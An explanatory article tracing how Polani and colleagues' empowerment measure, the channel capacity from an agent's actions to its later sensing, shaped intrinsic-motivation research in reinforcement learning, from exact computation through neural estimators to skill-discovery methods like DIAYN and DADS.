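# How Daniel Polani's empowerment influenced intrinsic motivation research in machine learning

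## Empowerment before deep learning, 2005 to 2014

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They wanted a single quantity that would rank situations for any agent, whatever its body and even if it had no assigned task. Their slogan was "keep your options open". Machine-learning researchers took up the idea about a decade later as one form of intrinsic motivation.

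Intrinsic motivation is a drive or reward that an agent computes for itself, without a task set from outside. The term comes from psychology, where it covers things people do for their own sake, such as play. Most early computational versions were about learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity, from 1991, rewards an agent for finding new things that it can learn to predict. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, separate motives like this one, which depend on what the agent has already experienced, from empowerment, which depends only on the agent's current state. Empowerment therefore still gives an agent preferences when it has nothing left to learn and curiosity no longer rewards it.

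### The definition

The definition of empowerment uses two quantities from information theory, mutual information and channel capacity. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose X is a message sent through a noisy channel and Y is what comes out. The mutual information between them depends on the noise and on how often the sender uses each message. A sender who always sends the same message conveys nothing, even if the channel has no noise. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information the channel allows over all ways of choosing the input, so it doesn't depend on how often a particular sender uses each message.

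Klyubin and his co-authors treat the world as such a channel, with the agent at both ends. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions and, n steps later, "receives" a sensor reading. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the starting state, A is the sequence of n actions, S′ is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the source distribution, the probability that the agent chooses each sequence. The 2005 equation leaves out s, although the maps in the first paper already show a separate value for each starting position. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) wrote out the equation for each starting state in *Keep Your Options Open*.

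This formula rests on several choices, which later researchers changed one at a time. Its input is an open-loop sequence of actions, meaning the agent fixes all n actions in advance and does not look at its sensors until the end. This is convenient because each sequence can then be treated as a single action. In their review *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani guessed that closed-loop behaviour, in which the agent reacts along the way, would make little difference in most scenarios and take far more computation.

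The output is the agent's own sensor reading, so influence that the agent cannot perceive does not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that you are able to make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, you will never know you have that control, and it does not increase your empowerment.

Because empowerment is a maximum over p(a), it measures what the agent could do from s, regardless of how the agent actually behaves. The experimenter picks the horizon n. Empowerment gives each state a value but doesn't specify which actions to take, so the agent needs a separate policy that moves it towards states with high values.

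### A grid world

In a simple example, an agent on a grid can step in any of four directions or stay put. It senses its position, every action has exactly one outcome, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. With a horizon of one step, the five actions available in an open cell lead to five different positions, so empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so there are only three outcomes and empowerment is log2 3, or 1.58 bits.

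The corner also shows why the maximisation is needed. An agent that chose its five actions equally often there would stay in place three times out of five and reach each neighbouring cell one time in five, giving a mutual information of only 1.37 bits. To get the maximum of 1.58 bits, the agent has to choose each of the two possible moves with probability one third and split the remaining third among the three actions that do nothing.

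The gap between the mutual information under uniform choice and the capacity can be much larger than 0.2 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives an example with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With uniform choice, the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), close to the value for no influence at all. The capacity is 0.69 nats, the value for two distinct options. Longer horizons widen the gap, because many long action sequences tend to end in the same state. In another example from the paper, a state offers two real options and an inescapable trap. At five steps, uniform choice gives the equivalent of 1.14 distinguishable outcomes, while maximisation still gives 2.

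In a deterministic world with discrete states, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. The actions fully determine the outcome, so making all reachable outcomes equally likely maximizes the information between them. On an infinite grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits.

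Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the grid. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can both push the box and see where it is, empowerment near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box. The same formula produced all three results, which is the best evidence in the early papers for their claim of generality. In a 10 × 10 maze, cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all other cells, although the calculation covers only ten steps.

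### What it was for

Researchers first used empowerment to rank states when the agent already knew the dynamics around it. Klyubin and his co-authors acknowledged in 2008 that the measure does not specify how to reach a good state, so they added a very simple rule. The agent tries each action in a model of the world, computes the empowerment of the resulting state, and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment.

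They tested this on a standard control problem, a pole hinged to a moving cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. With a horizon of ten actions, it had 1,024 sequences to consider, and its sensor measured the pole's angle. The agent balanced the pole without being told to. Past a critical angle, no sequence could affect where the pole ended up, and empowerment fell abruptly to zero. Empowerment was 0.07 bits higher when the pole was leaning to one side and swinging back than when it was upright, but the agent could not reach such states by its own actions.

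Salge and colleagues write in their review that empowerment "is not designed to *explore* the environment". An agent that knows little about the world but is in a highly empowered state has no reason to leave, whereas a curious agent would have one. They call empowerment a complement to curiosity and name two other limits. First, an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out someone's goal if it lies in a state with few options. Second, a longer horizon is not always better, because an agent that can get from anywhere to anywhere in 100 steps has the same 100-step empowerment in every cell and so has no basis for preferring one cell to another.

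Empowerment was motivated at least as much by biology as by computation. Death provides only sparse feedback, and Klyubin and colleagues suggested that a local measure of control might help organisms to survive and make evolution's search easier. They hypothesised that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and that evolution fits sensors and bodies to each other in ways that raise it. A third hypothesis, that empowerment is useful for artificial agents with many different tasks, matters more for the later machine-learning work. In simulations that evolved sensors for high empowerment, the best sensor for an agent near a signal source measured the agent's displacement from the source, while the best sensor for an agent 12 cells away measured only direction. Because the experimenters selected for empowerment directly, this result cannot show that natural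 evolution does the same. Salge and his co-authors regarded none of the hypotheses as settled.

### Computing it

In worlds that aren't deterministic, counting outcomes doesn't give the capacity, because one action sequence can have several results and the results of different sequences can overlap. The standard way to compute the capacity in these worlds is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, from 1972. It starts by giving all sequences equal probability. For each sequence, it computes a score d, which measures how much that sequence's distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution under the current probabilities. It then multiplies each sequence's probability by exp(d) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one, which shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive results. It repeats these steps until the estimate of capacity stops changing.

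In the corner cell, each of the five actions starts with probability 1/5, and the outcome "same cell" has probability 3/5. The three actions that leave the agent in place get d = log(5/3), and the two that move it get d = log 5. Multiplying and rescaling gives 1/9 to each of the three and 1/3 to each of the two, so one round reaches the optimum. In a noisy world, this takes many rounds.

Empowerment is hard to compute over many steps because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions and n steps, there are 5ⁿ sequences. Ten steps from an open cell can reach only 221 different cells, but there are almost 9.8 million ways to take them. In the version for continuous states that Jung and his co-authors used, each round compares every sequence with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. The whole calculation gives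 the empowerment of just one state, and a greedy agent has to repeat it for every state that its next action might lead to.

In a continuous world without noise, where actions and sensors take real values, an agent can in principle pass unlimited information through the channel from its actions to its sensors, so its empowerment is infinite. Even with a finite list of actions, each action in a noiseless simulation usually leads to a different outcome, so all states get the same maximal value. Researchers therefore have to add noise, and the amount they choose affects the result.

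Jung and colleagues kept the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm and a short list of discrete actions but let the states be continuous. They assumed that each sequence leads to a Gaussian cloud of outcomes, and they estimated the scores by drawing 200 random samples from each cloud. They tried the method on three simulated machines whose dynamics the agent knew:

- A pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. With a horizon of three steps and 125 sequences, the agent swung it back and forth, brought it upright and held it there. The path was nearly the same as the one they computed by optimal control for an explicit swing-up goal.
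- A bicycle that falls over unless someone steers it. Again with a horizon of three, the agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and many of the failures were physically unavoidable.
- An acrobot, a two-part arm that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has a motor only at the hips. With a horizon of five, the agent swung it up into a handstand and balanced it.

In the acrobot experiment, one of the agent's three actions was a ready-made balancing controller that works only close to the handstand. The agent found the way up and the moment to switch to this controller, but it did not work out how to balance. Although the formula may be universal, Jung and his co-authors acknowledge that they chose the horizon, time step and noise for each machine by trial and error.

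In a second pendulum experiment, the agent also had to learn the dynamics. It used Gaussian processes, a regression method that predicts the distribution over next states that the capacity formula needs. To look several steps ahead, it used the mean of each prediction as the starting point for the next. Where the model was uncertain, the program raised the state's score towards the highest value empowerment could take, so the agent favoured unfamiliar states until it had tried them. Its exploration therefore did not come from empowerment alone.

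All this was too slow to run on a robot in real time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, gave up some accuracy for speed. Near a given state they replaced the true dynamics with a linear approximation, S′ = TA + Z, where T is a matrix and Z is Gaussian noise. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits this into separate channels that do not interfere with each other, and the capacity becomes

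C = max over the Pᵢ of Σ ½ log2(1 + gᵢPᵢ), where the Pᵢ add up to at most P.

The gain gᵢ measures how strongly channel i carries the agent's actions through to its sensors, and P limits the size of the actions. The standard water-filling procedure allocates power to the strongest channel first and adds weaker ones as returns diminish. This avoids listing action sequences and allows continuous actions.

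The drawback is that the result now depends on P. Depending on P and the time step, the pendulum swung up and stopped at the top, kept oscillating, or never left the bottom. Only the strongest channel contributes when power is low, but the weaker one also contributes as power increases, which can reverse the ranking of two states. Salge and his co-authors noticed that the change roughly coincides with the motor becoming strong enough to lift the pendulum without a run-up, and an agent with a strong motor arguably has no need to wait at the top. Still, at every power level they tried, the pendulum reached the top with at least one time step, so the failures came from the approximation's settings and not from a lack of strength.

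In 2014, Salge and colleagues found a faster way to estimate empowerment in discrete, deterministic worlds. They tried a random subset of the action sequences, counted the different outcomes, and took the logarithm. The estimate approaches the true value from below, slowly if some outcomes are rare. For example, an outcome that one random sequence in a hundred produces has only a 63% chance of turning up in 100 tries. They used the method in a three-dimensional block world modelled on Minecraft, where agents with different abilities rebuilt their surroundings in recognisably different ways.

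Each of these methods needed a model of the dynamics, either supplied or learned, before it could assign values. None of the machines in the continuous experiments had more than four state variables.

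## Estimating empowerment with neural networks, from 2015

By 2014, no method could compute empowerment for an agent that sees through a camera and has no model of its world. Even a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible values, far too many for the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to go through. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) replaced the exact capacity with a variational lower bound, which never exceeds the true mutual information. They made this bound as large as possible by training neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that a program adjusts step by step using data. Both worked at Google DeepMind, and they thank Daniel Polani for "invaluable guidance and feedback".

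### A bound that needs only samples

The mutual information between an agent's actions and the outcome is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term measures how uncertain an observer is about the agent's action sequence before seeing the result, and the second measures how uncertain the observer is afterwards. The first term is easy to compute because the agent has access to its own source distribution, but the second requires the true probability of each action sequence given the agent's start and end states, which is hard to compute because it depends on the dynamics.

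Mohamed and Rezende replace this true probability with a decoder q(a | s, s′), a network that guesses the actions from the start and end states. An observer who relies on an imperfect decoder is, on average, at least as surprised by the real actions as one who knows the true probabilities. Replacing the second term with this larger surprise can only lower the total:

I ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)]

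E[ ] means the average over actions drawn from the source and the outcomes they produce. David Barber and Felix Agakov had derived this bound in 2003 for other purposes. The bound equals the mutual information when the decoder is exact.

The dynamics enter the bound only through that average, so the agent doesn't need a transition model. It can draw an action sequence from its source, carry it out, observe the result and check how much probability the decoder gave to the actions it took. Enough trials give a good estimate of the average, and the agent never has to calculate how likely a particular image was.

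In the corner cell of the grid world, the best source leaves the agent in place one time in three and has an entropy of 2.11 bits. An exact decoder identifies the real moves with certainty but has to guess among three actions when the agent stayed put, so its average log loss is 0.53 bits. Subtracting this loss from the entropy gives a bound of 1.58 bits, which equals the true empowerment. A decoder that ignored the outcome and gave every action a probability of one fifth would have a loss of 2.32 bits, and the bound would be −0.21. A poor decoder therefore underestimates a state's empowerment, and it can also rank states in the wrong order if it is worse in some than in others.

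### Learning the decoder and the source

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it fits the decoder by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the actions that led from each start state to each end state in stored experience. The decoder predicts the first action from the two states, and each later action from the same two states and the preceding action. This keeps computation roughly proportional to the horizon, whereas the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with it.

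The second step improves the source. For a fixed decoder, the best source has a simple form:

p(a | s) = exp(β E[log q(a | s, s′)]) / Z(s)

The average is over the outcomes of one sequence, and Z(s) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. The source gives higher probability to sequences that the decoder can identify from their outcomes. In the corner cell with β = 1, suppose the agent starts by choosing its actions equally often. The exact decoder then gives 1/3 to each of the three useless actions and 1 to each real move. Dividing these numbers by their total, 3, gives the best source, and the empowerment is log2 3. Mohamed and Rezende show that, with an exact decoder, this update reproduces the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

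The parameter β sets how tightly they limit the source's entropy. Without this limit, the maximisation can break down when actions are continuous, because the source can spread its actions ever more widely. At β = 1 the objective is the original bound. A higher β gives entropy less weight and lowers the estimate. In an open grid cell, for example, β = 2 would halve the estimate from 2.32 bits to 1.16.

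One obstacle remains. Computing Z(s) means adding up a term for every possible sequence, which is the enumeration they wanted to avoid. They therefore train a second network, h(a | s), which produces proper probabilities, together with a third, ψ(s), which produces a single number for each state. Training makes the two sides of this equation as close as possible in squared error:

β log q(a | s, s′) ≈ log h(a | s) + ψ(s)

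Because the probabilities in h must add up to one, ψ(s) has to fit the remaining term, log Z(s). The maximum of the objective is log Z(s)/β, so ψ(s)/β estimates empowerment with only one pass through a network. Because ψ is fitted, the estimate can be too high or too low, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

The source serves only to measure empowerment. The agent chooses actions by the greedy rule from the earlier work, picking the one whose next state has the highest expected value. Using that rule still requires knowing where each action would lead one step ahead, even though the estimator doesn't require this. As an alternative, Mohamed and Rezende mention standard reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward.

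### Tests from pixels

All the experiments used a horizon of five steps. In the grid worlds, the agent saw only images. A convolutional network turned each image into a list of 100 numbers, which served as the state. The algorithm trained this network along with the others.

To check their estimates, Mohamed and Rezende computed exact empowerment in rooms with at most 400 states. Both methods gave the highest values in the same places: the middle of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped one, and near the doors in a two-room world. In the two-room world, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. The estimates therefore didn't equal the exact values, but they ranked the cells almost perfectly, which is enough for an agent that only compares states.

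The other scenes contain moving or movable objects and have too many states for an exact calculation:

- **Boxes.** Empowerment was low around a fixed box and high around a movable one, as in the earlier grid-world results. The agent saw the box in its image, so nobody had to decide whether to include it in the state.
- **Key and door.** Two rooms were separated by a locked door. Before the agent had the key, empowerment was highest near the key. Afterwards it was highest near the door.
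- **Lava.** Lava spread through a maze and reset the agent on contact. The agent had nine actions, including laying bricks, and it walled off the entrance to a corridor.
- **Predator.** In a three-dimensional physics simulation, another sphere chased the agent and sent it to a random location when it caught it. Here the agent received positions and velocities and chose a continuous force. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

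Nobody told the agent what a key or lava was for, yet the same objective produced sensible behaviour each time. But the agent's behaviour is the only evidence from these scenes, and they were small worlds where someone who knows the definition of empowerment could have guessed where it would be high. The accuracy of the estimates outside the static rooms is unknown.

### Learning through a model

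In the same year, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), at the Technical University of Munich, estimated empowerment without a decoder in *Efficient Empowerment*. They were interested in robots, whose states and actions are continuous. Salge and colleagues had said in 2013 that this setting still needed good, fast approximations. Karl and colleagues assumed that each action leads to a Gaussian distribution over next states, with a network supplying its mean and variance. Empowerment then depends on how far each action's distribution lies from the average distribution over all actions. They computed the average distribution in a single pass by feeding the network the mean and variance of the action instead of one definite action, and used a standard formula for the distance between two Gaussians.

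This short paper reports one experiment, which uses a pendulum with known dynamics and computes empowerment over a horizon of one step. Empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still. The group left the use of learned dynamics to future work.

Two years later, Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, now at Volkswagen, adopted the decoder but kept the model. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), they used the same bound as Mohamed and Rezende but objected to how the earlier paper had optimised the source. They argue that without a model, maximising the bound over the source only maximises the source's entropy, which is why the earlier method needed a limit on entropy. The outcomes in stored experience are fixed, so adjusting the source changes only the H(A | s) term, and the source moves towards choosing every action equally often. As the earlier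 examples showed, choosing that way can fall well short of the capacity.

The objection applies to following the gradient of the bound on old data, not to the formula with exp(β E[log q]), which gave the right answer in the corner. Karl and colleagues acknowledge that the squared-error fit ties the source to the decoder, but they complain that it does so indirectly.

Their own solution is a differentiable model, which lets the program calculate how a small change in an action would change the next state. The program draws an action from the source, uses the model to predict the next state and scores how well the decoder identifies the action. It then traces this score back through the predicted state to the source and adjusts the source to make its actions easier to recognise. Training now trades off the bound's two terms, and the entropy needs no cap. Mohamed and Rezende had sketched this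 version in an appendix but left it out of their main experiments because they found their model-based methods less efficient.

When the dynamics are unknown, Karl and colleagues learn them with a Deep Variational Bayes Filter, which some of them had published earlier that year. The filter compresses the sensor readings into a latent state, a list of numbers intended to hold everything needed to predict what comes next. One network infers the latent state from the readings, a second predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and a third reconstructs the readings. They train all three to make recorded sequences of readings as probable as possible, given the actions. The predicted state is a smooth function of the current state, the action and random noise, so it is differentiable, as required. The agent computes empowerment in this latent space.

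The program trains the source, the decoder and the acting policy together. It simulates a run of T steps with the acting policy. At each state, it also draws one action from the source, simulates one step and scores the result with the decoder, which gives a rough estimate of the state's empowerment. It then adjusts all three networks to increase the sum of these estimates over the run. Because the gradient passes through the simulated steps, the acting policy can learn to pass through states with low empowerment to reach states with more, which a greedy agent cannot do. After training, the agent runs only the policy network, once per step, and no longer computes empowerment. This is fast enough for real-time control.

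On the pendulum, with known dynamics and continuous torque, the policy reliably swung the pendulum up and balanced it. In the remaining experiments the agent had to learn the dynamics:

- **One ball in a box.** The walls absorb any push towards them. The empowered ball moved to the middle, whereas a ball with random actions tended to get stuck at the walls.
- **Four balls in a box.** Each ball had 44 sensor readings, 40 of them laser measurements of distance. The balls avoided the walls and each other but also stayed fairly close together. The laser readings change more when another ball is near, so closeness itself raises empowerment.
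- **A two-legged walker.** The agent learned to balance. A walker that has fallen over can still move its legs, but little else changes when it does.

The second result depends on the choice of sensors, since without lasers, staying near the others would not have raised the ball's empowerment in the same way. In the third, the simulator normally rewards moving forward and penalizes falling. Empowerment took the place of the penalty for falling, but it did not specifically reward walking.

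### Adding up single steps

In most of these experiments, Karl and colleagues calculated one-step empowerment, the influence of a single action on the next state, and added it up over the states the policy visited. This sum measures something different from empowerment over many steps, but it is much easier to learn because the decoder has to identify one action instead of a whole sequence.

Suppose an agent stands in a lobby with four doors. Each leads to a different small room, and every action in any of those rooms takes the agent to the same corridor. One-step empowerment is 2 bits in the lobby and 0 in the rooms, so the sum over two steps is 2 bits. Two-step empowerment in the lobby is 0, because every pair of actions ends in the corridor. A second lobby has only one exit, which leads to a junction where the agent can choose between two paths. For this lobby, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit,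 and two-step empowerment is also 1 bit. The original definition therefore ranks the second lobby higher, but the sum ranks the first higher because it counts influence that disappears one step later.

Karl and colleagues checked whether this mattered in two of their tasks. For the single ball, they trained one policy on 10-step empowerment and another on the sum, and the ball spent its time in very similar places under both. For the pendulum, 5-step empowerment also peaked at the upright position and rose steadily along a path towards it. Both are smooth mechanical systems in which the effect of a push usually lasts for several steps, so they are unlikely to show the difference. The comparisons support the shortcut for such systems but provide little evidence about worlds with doors, traps or resets.

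### Gaussian channels

Other researchers, including Polani, avoided the decoder by building on the 2013 linear approximation, which computes the capacity by water-filling and doesn't require training the source separately.

The first question was how to choose the horizon, which experimenters had always picked by hand. In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) worked out the capacity of continuous-time linear systems when the total power of the control signal is limited. In their example, capacity stopped growing as the horizon lengthened, because only a recent stretch of the signal still affected the outcome. The length of that stretch depends on how quickly the system responds, so in such cases the horizon could be chosen from the system's dynamics.

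These calculations assume that the equations of motion are known. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, learned the channel from experience instead. Their method, Latent-GCE, uses one network to compress observations and another to compress action sequences. A third produces a matrix G for each state, such that

latent outcome ≈ G(latent state) × latent actions

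The program trains the networks to predict outcomes in this form and to reconstruct the original observations and actions, then computes the capacity by water-filling. The capacity is exact for the fitted channel, but the fit may be poor if the world doesn't have this structure.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent-GCE with the two decoder methods. All three kept a ball near the middle of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. It also balanced the pendulum using 64 × 64 images, from which Mohamed and Rezende's estimator failed to give the upright position a high value. With a horizon of 64 steps, Latent-GCE also kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) later used their own code to reproduce the difference between Latent-GCE and Mohamed and Rezende's estimator on a pendulum.

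The failure of Karl and colleagues' method on the pendulum is harder to interpret, because they had reported that it reliably swung the pendulum up when given the exact equations of motion. Zhao and colleagues found that its map of empowerment resembled the correct one but was less smooth. However, they computed the "correct" map from a linear Gaussian approximation of the pendulum, the same form that their own method, Latent-GCE, assumes. This gives Latent-GCE an advantage when the maps are compared, though the balancing result doesn't depend on the map.

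The linear approximation also helps explain why empowered agents often end up balancing things. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman, Polani and colleagues, 2023) showed that for weak actions, empowerment depends on how sensitive later states are to earlier actions. Near an unstable balance point, a small push grows into a large difference, so a weak agent has the most influence there. Measuring the effect of one action after a long delay gives a version of the Lyapunov exponent (the standard measure of how fast small differences grow) that covers only the directions in which the agent can push. With known dynamics and a half-second horizon, the paper's agent swung up a pendulum in about 13 seconds. It also raised and balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint.

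All these methods still give each state a value and use a separate policy to choose actions. The value is now either an estimate built on a lower bound or the capacity of a simplified channel. In the methods that learn from images or long lists of readings, the channel's output is now a state learned by a network instead of the sensor reading. The 2005 definition already excluded influence that the agent's sensors miss, and using a learned state also excludes influence that the sensors register but the network leaves out.

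## Replacing action sequences with learned skills, from 2016

Mohamed and Rezende's estimator could handle images, but it still measured the influence of open-loop action sequences. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra at DeepMind replaced the sequences with skills. A skill, which some papers call an option, is a closed-loop policy selected by a code z. The agent picks z at the start and then chooses each action after seeing the current state. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra credit the empowerment literature for their measure and thank Polani for discussions.

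### Why open-loop sequences underestimate control

Gregor and his co-authors built a "dangerous" grid world to show how badly open-loop sequences can underestimate an agent's control. A corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard's. On one colour only moving left or right works, and on the other only moving up or down. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Even a correct move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

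An agent that can see its position crosses the square safely, but one that commits to its actions in advance soon loses track of which colour it is on. If one correct move in five fails, the best open-loop plan is to alternate between the two kinds of move, which avoids the trap only 13% of the time over ten moves. The group computed exact open-loop empowerment for horizons of one to six steps. It was very low inside the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent using skills learned to travel to different parts of the square.

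Salge and his co-authors guessed that closed-loop behaviour would rarely matter. That is right when the outcome of every action is certain, because the agent can then work out in advance everything it would see, but it is wrong when small accidents change which action is safe. Gregor and colleagues give the example of driving through a city, where a driver who fixed every movement beforehand would almost certainly crash.

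### Variational Intrinsic Control

The new objective is the mutual information between the skill and the state in which it ends:

I(Z; S_f | s₀) = H(Z | s₀) − H(Z | S_f, s₀)

This is the earlier formula with a skill in place of the action sequence, and the same variational bound applies. The decoder q now infers the skill from the start and end states. The policy learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

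r = log q(z | s₀, s_f) − log p(z | s₀)

With 30 equally likely skills, the reward is log 30, or 3.4 nats, when the decoder gives the right skill a probability of 1. The reward is zero when that probability is 1/30, the same as chance, and negative when it is lower. On average, the reward equals the bound on the mutual information.

After each attempt, the program trains the decoder to recognise the skill and trains the policy to earn more reward. It also adjusts the source to choose high-reward skills more often, which keeps the 2005 definition's maximisation over the source. The horizon, the number of steps before the outcome, is no longer fixed because a special action ends the skill.

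The method worked in small grid worlds with linear functions, where the agent learned 30 skills that each went to a different area. It failed when Gregor and colleagues substituted neural networks, because the reward was noisy and kept changing as the decoder learned. They got it to work by alternating between training the policy and updating the reward, keeping the other fixed each time. With continuous codes, only some runs succeeded.

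The other difficulty was that the reward discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the decoder has not yet learned which skill leads there and usually predicts the wrong one. The agent therefore gets a low reward, even though the new state might increase its control in the long run.

They designed a second algorithm to avoid both problems. It has no separate code, and the actions the agent chooses along the way serve as the skill. The decoder predicts each action from what the agent has seen so far and from the final observation, so it can learn from any experience, including random behaviour. The reward is the sum of log q − log p over the individual actions.

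This version worked with neural networks and images. In one test, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower the value of either one, and the program then drew a random image of the new digit. Over ten actions the agent achieved 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes. That is close to the 100 possible pairs of digits and far below the 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, so the agent had learned to ignore the handwriting, which it could not control.

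The comparison of open and closed loops also used the second algorithm. The grid had 25 × 25 cells and four rooms, and the world pushed the agent in a random direction after each of its 25 steps. The open-loop agent, whose networks received only the start and end states, achieved the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable end states, while the closed-loop agent achieved 45.9. In an open 6 × 6 grid with six steps, the figures were 2.7 and 5.8, so the closed-loop agent's advantage was much larger in the larger world. Noise still greatly reduced the closed-loop agent's figure for the four rooms, which was about 403 without it.

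These figures describe trained agents and are not exact capacities. In *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, Kwon (2020) showed that the second algorithm's reward omits a term when the environment is noisy. The missing term measures how much more likely each chance event becomes once the final state is known. Omitting it biases the reward, so training can settle on a suboptimal policy.

### Diversity Is All You Need

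Two years later, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, got skill learning to work with neural networks on simulated robots. Their method, DIAYN, maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

and rewards the agent at every step with

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

This differs from Variational Intrinsic Control in that the decoder predicts the skill from every state the agent visits, which gives the policy much more feedback than one reward at the end. The second term also encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can. To remain recognisable while acting randomly, a skill has to stay far from the states that other skills visit, because its random actions could otherwise lead it into them.

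Third, DIAYN fixes the source so that every skill is equally likely. In Variational Intrinsic Control, the skills that are already most distinctive earn the most reward, so the source samples them more often and they get most of the training. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the "Matthew effect". When they ran the older method on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it soon used only a handful of its skills, while DIAYN kept using all of them.

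Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, but not in a straight line. A second policy then learned to choose among these skills to get the cheetah over hurdles and the ant through a series of waypoints. The ant did better when the decoder received only its centre of mass. Restricting the decoder's input is much like choosing the agent's sensors in the 2005 definition, because both determine which kinds of influence count.

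Eysenbach and colleagues write that their objective can be interpreted as maximising the empowerment of a hierarchical agent whose actions are skills. They cite Mohamed and Rezende and the 2011 paper by Jung, Polani and Stone for the idea of empowerment, but not the 2005 papers. Their formula drops the start state. All the skills begin where the episode begins, and the formula gives one number for the whole set, so it cannot rank states as empowerment was meant to do.

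### Predictable skills

The current state returns in DADS, the method that Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*. Its objective is the mutual information between the skill and the very next state:

I(S′; Z | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, Z)

Instead of a decoder that works backwards from state to skill, DADS trains a network q(s′ | s, z) that predicts the next state from the current one and the skill. The reward compares this prediction with the average prediction over skills drawn at random from the source:

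r = log [ q(s′ | s, z) / average of q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ]

Suppose there are four skills, and each always moves the agent in its own direction. The observed state has a probability of 1 under the skill the agent used and an average probability of 1/4 across all four skills, so the reward is 2 bits. The reward is lower if the skill's effect is hard to predict or if other skills have the same effect.

Averaging over the source is an approximation because it treats all skills as equally likely in every state. An agent that has been running a "go left" skill is mostly on the left, so the skills are not equally likely there. The reward therefore measures how much a new choice of skill would influence the next step, which is close to one-step empowerment with a fixed source. Like the sums that Karl and colleagues used, it can count influence that disappears a step later.

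Sharma and his co-authors wanted skills to be predictable because that makes planning easier. Given a goal, their planner simulates several sequences of skills with the learned network, picks the best, runs its first skill for a few steps and then plans again. With this planner, a simulated humanoid followed a series of goals without further training.

DADS draws less directly on empowerment. Sharma and colleagues take the principle of learning distinguishable skills from earlier work, including Variational Intrinsic Control and DIAYN. They separately cite Klyubin's 2005 work and Mohamed and Rezende as examples of intrinsic motivation that drives exploration, although Salge and his co-authors had written that empowerment was not meant for exploration.

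### Does a fixed source lose anything?

DIAYN and DADS both stopped optimising the source, although empowerment is a capacity because it is maximised over the source. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, objected that through such changes "the initial context of empowerment is often lost". They ran DIAYN with 50 skills and reproduced its success on several tasks, including the hopper, a one-legged robot. On the half-cheetah, however, the agent learned no running skills, which Eysenbach and colleagues had reported. It learned to hold still poses instead, some of them lying on its back. The decoder could easily distinguish these poses, so they satisfied the agent's objective.

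Božić and colleagues blame two departures from empowerment. First, the source distribution, from which skills are drawn, no longer depends on the state and stays fixed during learning. Second, the agent keeps one skill for the whole episode, so it never has to start a new skill from a bad position, where the skills might be hard to tell apart and would bring little reward.

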